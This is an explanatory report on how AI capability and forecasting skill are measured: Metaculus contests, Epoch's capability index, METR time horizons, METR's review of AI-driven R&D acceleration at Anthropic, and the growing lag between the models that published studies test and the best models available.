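The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which people and AI systems answer the same questions over about four months. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans came first and second and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On September 5 an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to an *Economist* article in Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

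The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals. Its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and with about 50 questions, luck strongly affects who wins. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". A year earlier, he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

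A Cup ranking also depends on who is counted. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But most entrants answer only some of the questions. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that 33rd place is in the lower half among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### Which claims hold up with new forecasts on both sides

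Only the Metaculus contest between bots and professionals compares new forecasts from both on the same questions. Combining its two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bot team a score of about −1.0, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 2. So the claim that professionals are far ahead no longer holds for short-term questions. Nor has anyone shown that AI is ahead, although Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. The two can be treated as equal if a five-point gap is too small to matter, but not yet if a two-point gap matters.

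The institute's claim of parity therefore agrees with better evidence, though its own comparison could not establish parity. Its new round will remove the two-year gap between the human and AI forecasts. Good Judgment expects that round only to "reset the clock" if the superforecasters again work alone and forecast once. It would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

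These results cover only certain kinds of forecast. Competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked their predictions over several years. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

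AI forecasts are already far cheaper and faster than those of expert humans. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That difference probably matters more than a point or two of accuracy to a company that needs hundreds of short-term forecasts.

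## How is AI's rate of progress measured when tests keep saturating?

Researchers can keep measuring AI's progress after a benchmark saturates by linking it statistically to harder benchmarks, or rating tasks by how long people take to complete them. Both approaches suggest that frontier models, the most capable AI models publicly available at a given date, have improved faster since 2024 than before. The estimated rate is more robust than the estimates for individual models. But nobody has shown that a unit of progress means the same thing at the top of either scale as at the bottom.

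### Scores near 0 and near 100

In July 2025 Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem in it that had defeated every earlier AI. About 14 months after introducing the tier, Epoch AI declared it saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

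Percentage scores hide progress when they are close to 0% or 100%. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a model starts at 0.5% and each new version raises the odds tenfold. The scores would be 0.5%, 5%, 33%, 83%, 98% and 99.8%. Someone who saw only the first two would think the models were hardly improving, and someone who saw only the last two would think they had stopped improving.

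Even when scores are in the middle of a test's range, the amount of progress depends on how one counts it. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the best scores on two benchmarks over most of 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to 25%. On GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions, it rose from 75% to 85%. Humanity's Last Exam shows more progress in percentage points, but models eliminated a larger share of their errors on GPQA Diamond (two fifths, compared with about a fifth).

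### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (C − D))),

where s is the score as a share of the maximum, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Exam designers use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who have taken different tests.

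For example, take two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160 and an α of 0.2:

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easier benchmark shows most of the progress from 130 to 140, and the harder one shows most of it from 160 to 170. The model at 150 links the two benchmarks because its scores on both are informative. If researchers introduced the harder benchmark only after every available model had saturated the easier one, they would have no good way to tell how much harder it was.

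The zero point and unit size of Epoch AI's capability index are arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then later rescaled the index so that the model scores 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one scoring 75, but readers can still use the index to see whether scores are rising faster or slower than before.

By this measure, progress sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. If the highest score had risen steadily by 14 points a year from the 137 scored by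 o1-mini, the first reasoning model, it would have been about 167 by then. The record is about half a year ahead of that pace, although individual scores can be off by several points.

The speedup may not extend to every kind of task. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change.

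### Difficulty in human working time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a human. The measure ignores how long the model takes, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

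Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the test that METR used until May 2026. It had 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the answer. About four professional engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, often because too few engineers succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times.

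For each model, METR fits the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's general ability and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task gets twice as long. (These are not the same α and β as in earlier formulas.) At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

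| Human time | Successful attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 of 20 (85%) | 84% |
| 1 hour | 12 of 20 (60%) | 63% |
| 4 hours | 8 of 20 (40%) | 37% |
| 16 hours | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16% |

With t in minutes, the best fit has α = 3.80 and β = 0.55. At 50% success, the left side of the equation is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β, or 6.9, and the horizon is about 120 minutes. At 80%, the left side is ln(4), or 1.39, and the horizon is 21 minutes.

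The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) warns that a model can get better at hard tasks and receive a lower 80% horizon as a result. In the example, if the model succeeds on six of the 16-hour attempts instead of three, the fitted curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises to 2.7 hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 21 minutes to 16, even though the model did no worse on any task.

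### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. This was about seven months in March 2025 and about four by early 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at 3.6 months. If d is the doubling time in months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

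The last column below starts from the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and gives the wait for a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 27 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 15 months |
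| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 14 months |

The fall in doubling time from seven months to four partly reflects the choice of period. The first estimate covered models going back to 2019, while the four-month trend appears in models released from 2024 onwards. METR also changed its tasks. When it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with the new set in January 2026, most results were within the old margins of error (METR, 2026), so the new tasks alone probably don't explain the faster trend.

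### Noisy horizons and a steadier trend

A test that measures tasks by how long they take humans can saturate like any other. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires some tasks the model usually completes and some it usually fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, models could take anywhere from 5 to 20 months to reach a one-month horizon, depending on where in the interval the true value lies.

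The choice of statistical method also matters more as the tasks run out. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a calculation mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

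The doubling time is less sensitive to these problems. In their November checks, Kinniment and colleagues found it more robust than the horizons themselves. This is partly because a change that halves every horizon moves the whole line down on a logarithmic chart but leaves its slope the same. Even a change that affects only the newest models may have little effect. If horizons doubled six times in two years and a correction then cut the latest one by 20%, the estimated doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 4.2.

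Even a well-measured past trend can be consistent with several futures. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The horizons also apply only to the kinds of tasks in the test, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's horizons are far shorter on companies' own work. METR has found that the time a task takes a human does little to predict whether a model will succeed when the task involves understanding video. In the November update it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

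### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans (t) makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing log₂(t) with a flexible curve fitted to the data. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models and assumed that the curve has the same shape for every model.

The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit, it predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

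This mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The METR chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability on its tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

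The labels could become more misleading as horizons grow. The longest tasks in the data took people about 30 hours, and beyond that, difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of time. Tasks that take a person a month might be much harder for AI than the straight line implies, or only slightly harder than tasks that take a week.

A more general problem is that scores on any scale of AI ability can show which of two models is better without showing how much better. Scoring 90% on a maths exam doesn't make a student 1.5 times as good at maths as one who scores 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 6 hours, and two months later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. That step was as large as all earlier progress in AI combined when measured in hours, but it was only one of about ten doublings since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which had a horizon of 30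 seconds.

Equal steps on the ECI don't necessarily represent equal amounts of progress either. If the index rises by 14 points a year while time horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points, so the same progress looks linear on the index and exponential in time horizons. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI applies to every benchmark. A different formula could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. People also design new benchmarks to separate the current best models, so a change in how they do this can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Because the ECI and time horizons both depend on such tests, an acceleration that appears in both could come from the tests themselves.

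Researchers can still measure when a model passes a fixed level, such as completing half the tasks that take people eight hours. But all this makes it harder to say that progress has become twice as fast, because that claim assumes a point gained this year represents as much progress as one gained two years ago.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, METR judged overall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. The company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times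 as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An earlier company estimate of 1.7 did not include the newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different account, in which Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. The two accounts lead to different forecasts because a single jump brings every later level forward by the same number of months, whereas a steeper slope brings distant levels forward by much more than near ones.

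METR also acknowledges that the comparison could exaggerate the speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used for comparison, a speedup of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its computing power faster than before. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, but calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If these contributions are additive, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI assistance. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on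 the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted.

Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

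Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

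Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high estimate of its rate of progress and reasons to prefer a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and fast progress appeals to investors. But it had also promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In an August report, it told the public that it had not yet reached that rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. A small change in method could move such an estimate past two, so the safety commitment depends on a more precise measurement than anyone can make.

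### Extrapolating a rate that changes

The crossing formula and the solar power forecasts both assume a roughly constant rate of improvement. AI's measured rate seems to have changed twice in little more than a year, first when reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and again, at least at Anthropic, in October 2025. Extending the older trend of 6 ECI points a year from o1-mini's score would have given an expected best score of about 150 in November 2026. The actual best score was 174, a difference of about 21 months of progress at the newer rate of 14 points a year.

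A small but persistent change in the rate has little effect at first and an enormous one later. The table shows how much a time horizon would grow if its first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% longer, the same time or 10% less:

| Each doubling takes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 7 times | 31 times | 106 times |
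| The same time | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| 10% less time than the last | 10 times | 415 times | 3.8 million times |

After a year, the margin of error for a single model would be wide enough to hide the differences between the three paths. In the bottom row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, which mostly shows that such a formula shouldn't be extended that far. Computing power, data or the time needed for experiments would probably limit growth first. METR saw no strong evidence of such limits at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but its view of these limits had changed several times during the study.

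A forecaster also has to choose how much of the past to use. Longer records gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's tests. But if progress has really sped up, a record that includes the slower years gives a trend that is too slow, and a record that starts after the change may be too short to trust. A three-year forecast based on one yearly change has a typical error about 60% larger than one based on five yearly changes, according to their formula when autocorrelation is ignored.

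Forecasters can give a date for each plausible rate of progress. Suppose a company's models need another 28 points on an index to reach some level, and they used to gain 14 points a year. At the old rate, they would take 24 months. With METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, they would take about 13 months, with a range of 9 to 16 months based on the interval around that estimate.

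## How quickly do published tests of AI go out of date?

Academic tests of AI are often out of date on the day they appear. In papers published around April 2026, the average tested model was more than a year and a half behind the best one available. Some findings still apply, because newer models share some of the weaknesses found in older ones. But few researchers rerun old tests, and some tests become hard to repeat. For example, a careful trial of AI's effect on experienced programmers became hard to repeat within a year because many of them no longer wanted to work without AI.

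### How far tested models are behind

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the delay across several fields. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303. They then used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result.

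For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using the ECI, a score that combines many benchmarks. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could do this, the median gap was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap represents about ten months of progress.

The gap also grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, with a 95% interval of 3.75 to 4.45. Researchers therefore moved to better models about two thirds as fast as companies released them. But the growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. Many of the 2023 papers tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available. Researchers then switched to GPT-4, which remained the most common choice until the third quarter of 2025, even as much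 better models came out. The average growth rate is therefore a poor guide to how the gap will change.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of such a general claim rose by 23% with each later year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor labelled a sample by hand to correct the AI's classifications. Using only one person's labels would change the estimate to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose were used. The audit doesn't separate general claims based on many leading models from those based on a single weak one, so some of them may be justified.

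### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

The gap between a tested model and what AI can do has three parts. The most obvious is age, when companies have released better models since the test. By the audit's count, the best model tested in 810 of 8,775 papers in 2025 was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of those papers named such a model. Most of the others mentioned just "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5.

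Price also matters, because companies often sell a cheaper, weaker model alongside the best one of the same generation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a better one of the same family and about the same age was available. The median difference was 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. The audit compares models released within 90 days of each other, and 2,588 of the comparisons are between GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that it dates exactly 90 days earlier. OpenAI gives a GPT-4 release date one day before that, which would exclude these comparisons and lower the median to 8.54.

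The remaining problem is that researchers often don't report a model's settings. Many models do better with a reasoning mode, with tools such as web search, or with software that lets them work in several steps. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it was incapable of the task or because it lacked something it needed. Among papers on models that can reason, researchers stated whether reasoning was on in 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of the full texts examined. For models that can use tools, they reported tool use in only 5.6% of full texts. The index gap doesn't capture this problem because Epoch AI scores each model by its best result across settings, so a model tested with reasoning off is further behind than its ECI score suggests.

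Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how these differences could add up on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. In their example, nine successive downgrades take the share of problems solved from 80.8%, the score of Claude Opus 4.6, to 9.9%. Only three of the downgrades were measured directly on that benchmark, and each of those also switched to an older model, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the settings.

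### From a medical test to a headline

Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical medical study from 2026 that has all three problems. Researchers ask GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning mode, to diagnose patients from written cases without worked examples, tools or web search, and it does badly. The researchers leave the exact model version and the testing software out of their methods section, and their abstract concludes that "LLMs [large language models] fail at clinical diagnosis".

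That weekend, a newspaper reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads the headline and the abstract reasonably concludes that language models can't diagnose patients, and other writers cite the study in advice to hospitals and regulators. The researchers reported their result honestly, but nothing in the headline or abstract shows that it came from a cheap model working without tools. Neither the researchers nor their readers know whether the best model of 2026 would have passed.

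### How much depends on guessed dates

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and researchers gave a date in only 18.4% of the full texts examined. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Different assumptions about dates, and about what "ChatGPT" means, give very different medians:

| Assumption or selection | Median gap in ECI points |
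|---|---|
| Test 180 days before publication (main estimate) | 10.45 |
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |

The 746 papers with a stated date have a median gap of only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Researchers who record the date may be more careful and choose newer models. Or most tests may take place much more than 180 days before publication, in which case the main estimate is too high. If the delay between testing and publication is a year, the full sample gives a similar figure, 3.83, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

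The test date helps determine whether researchers chose old models or publication took too long, but it matters much less to readers, who need to know how far behind the model is when they read the paper. Publication dates are known, and in papers published around April 2026, the average tested model scored 22.5 points below the best one then available, up from 7.6 points three years earlier. If the best available score keeps rising by 12.5 points a year, the gap will grow by the same amount each year after publication.

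The finding that the gap is growing is more reliable than any estimate of its size. It holds for every delay that Gringras and Salahshoor tried and on two other scales of AI ability. But the two human coders agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time, which was below the standard set in advance. The plan required the researchers to stop and revise the procedure. Instead, they adopted a mechanical rule for choosing the main model, usually the highest-scoring one listed, and did not repeat the human check.

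They had also expected negative findings to come from weaker models, which would mean outdated tests tend to make AI look worse than it is. The data did not support this. Models behind negative findings were on average 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those behind positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 further away. Age still matters more for a negative finding, because a newer model can usually do what an older one could and may also succeed where the older one failed.

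*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) also found a growing delay, using 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research. The delay is the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. It rose from an average of about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

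Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were among the furthest behind. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. They found that 62% of trials tested model families that developers had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies. But a two-year trial that starts with a current model may end with a discontinued one, so slow trials could produce the same pattern. The comparison of families still receiving updates also included only 22 trials.

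### What happens when researchers rerun a test

Only a new test can show whether an old finding still holds. One finding that has largely held is that language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Programmers build on packages of ready-made code, and an attacker can register an invented name and put malicious code there. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier study with five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026. All five still invented packages, and they had 104 invented names in common. Their error rates were close together, at about the level of the best commercial models of 2024. The high rates of the worst older models no longer applied, but the best models had hardly improved.

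Results for mental health were more mixed. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran existing tests of how well models respond to people seeking support. Most scores were within 0.05 of the originals, but replacing the tested models with newer ones changed several measures greatly. Another AI model often grades the answers in these tests, and on one dataset newer graders gave lower marks than older ones to the same answers. A researcher who updates both the tested model and the grader could therefore underestimate how much models have improved.

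Some findings last only weeks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models can apply rules with several exceptions, such as rules on who is eligible for a benefit. Six weeks later, several results for frontier models did not replicate with the same prompt and testing software, and the researchers withdrew one of their six findings.

The clearest reversal is in the Metaculus contest, where the professionals' large lead over AI forecasters in mid-2025 had almost disappeared a year later.

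These examples can't show how often old findings fail. Researchers choose which tests to rerun, and they may prefer those where they expect a change. A better estimate would require rerunning a random sample of old studies.

A good rerun also needs the old model, so that researchers can separate progress from small differences in procedure. But companies keep withdrawing old models, and by August 2026, ten of the fifteen models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) were no longer available. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) replicates a study that relied on three GPT models, all of which OpenAI planned to shut down that year. Missing details also make reruns harder. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) classed 64 software-engineering studies as impossible to reproduce, and in eight studies the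 researchers had not named the model.

Researchers can avoid some of this by planning from the start to rerun their tests on newer models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested six models in August 2026 and then, under the same conditions, five newer ones that were available in September.

### Programmers who took longer with AI

One of the best-known tests of AI in real work had a surprising result, and later work shows how hard such a test can be to repeat. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a programmer had defined a task, METR decided at random whether the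 programmer could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

METR reports the change in working time,

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

Measurements showed that the work took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning a 38% reduction.

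The programmers knew their code so well that AI had little to offer them, and their projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and correcting its work. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models. On the last point, one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

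METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took part again, along with 47 new ones, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026):

| Programmers | Start of the trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
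| 16 original | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The sign convention makes these figures easy to misread. METR (2026) reports a "speedup of -18%", which looks like a slowdown but means that tasks took 18% less time. A programmer who needs 18% less time per task can finish 22% more tasks in an hour. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) also corrects posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Both new intervals include zero, so the follow-up did not establish that AI saved any time.

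The evidence that the effect had changed is somewhat better. If the estimates for the original and returning programmers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But six of the original programmers were missing from the second trial, and METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so the two groups are not fully comparable.

### When few people want to work without AI

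The follow-up's main problem was that programmers had become less willing to work without AI. To measure AI's effect, METR needed them to do about half of their tasks without it, and more of them now refused. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another submitted tasks but didn't complete any that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

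A trial can understate the benefit of AI if people hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. With AI, the ten tasks take 80 hours instead of 100, which is 20% less. If the programmer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the other seven take 65 hours instead of 70, and the trial measures only a 7% reduction. As AI becomes more useful, people will hold back more such tasks, so a trial of this kind could show little change while the real benefit grows.

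Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that programmers could partly predict where AI would save time, but the data still exclude the tasks they held back.

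Surveys include people who would refuse to join a trial, but they depend on what people believe. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the question. For March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR was then running the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The groups and measures differed, but the programmers in that trial had also believed AI was helping.

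METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which no one had to give up AI. METR gave all participants the same task, making a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered only one task and measured the gain from one model to the next rather than the gain over working without AI. The method also works only while the older model is still available.

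### A reporting checklist and its cost

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers which model researchers tested and when, how that model compares with others, which settings they used and whether their conclusions match the evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject any paper that lacks three of the items: the exact model version, the kind of model the conclusions apply to (the best available or a cheaper one, for instance), and whether reasoning was turned on, if the model has that option.

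They estimate that reporting these three items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. For the hypothetical medical study, the sentences could be: "We tested gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which has no reasoning mode, without tools or web search. Our conclusions apply to low-cost models and not to the best models available in 2026." Adding them would take the researchers a few minutes and make the newspaper's headline much harder to justify.

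The full checklist includes the test date, but these three items do not. Missing dates caused much of the audit's uncertainty, and adding one would take only a few more words. A separate specification for the checklist requires both the date and the model version, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled it with the three-item list.

A checklist also needs enforcement. Reporting guidelines for medical trials of AI already require the version, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found it for only half of the randomised trials that named a model. (PubMed records contain abstracts, so some of the others may give it in the full text.)

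Even when a paper clearly states that it tested an old model, the test is still out of date, and testing better models costs more. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) needed more than 3,000 requests to AI models to repeat just two parts of an earlier study. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research grants should cover such costs. Otherwise, independent researchers may keep testing older models they can use for free, and only a few wealthy laboratories would test the best ones.

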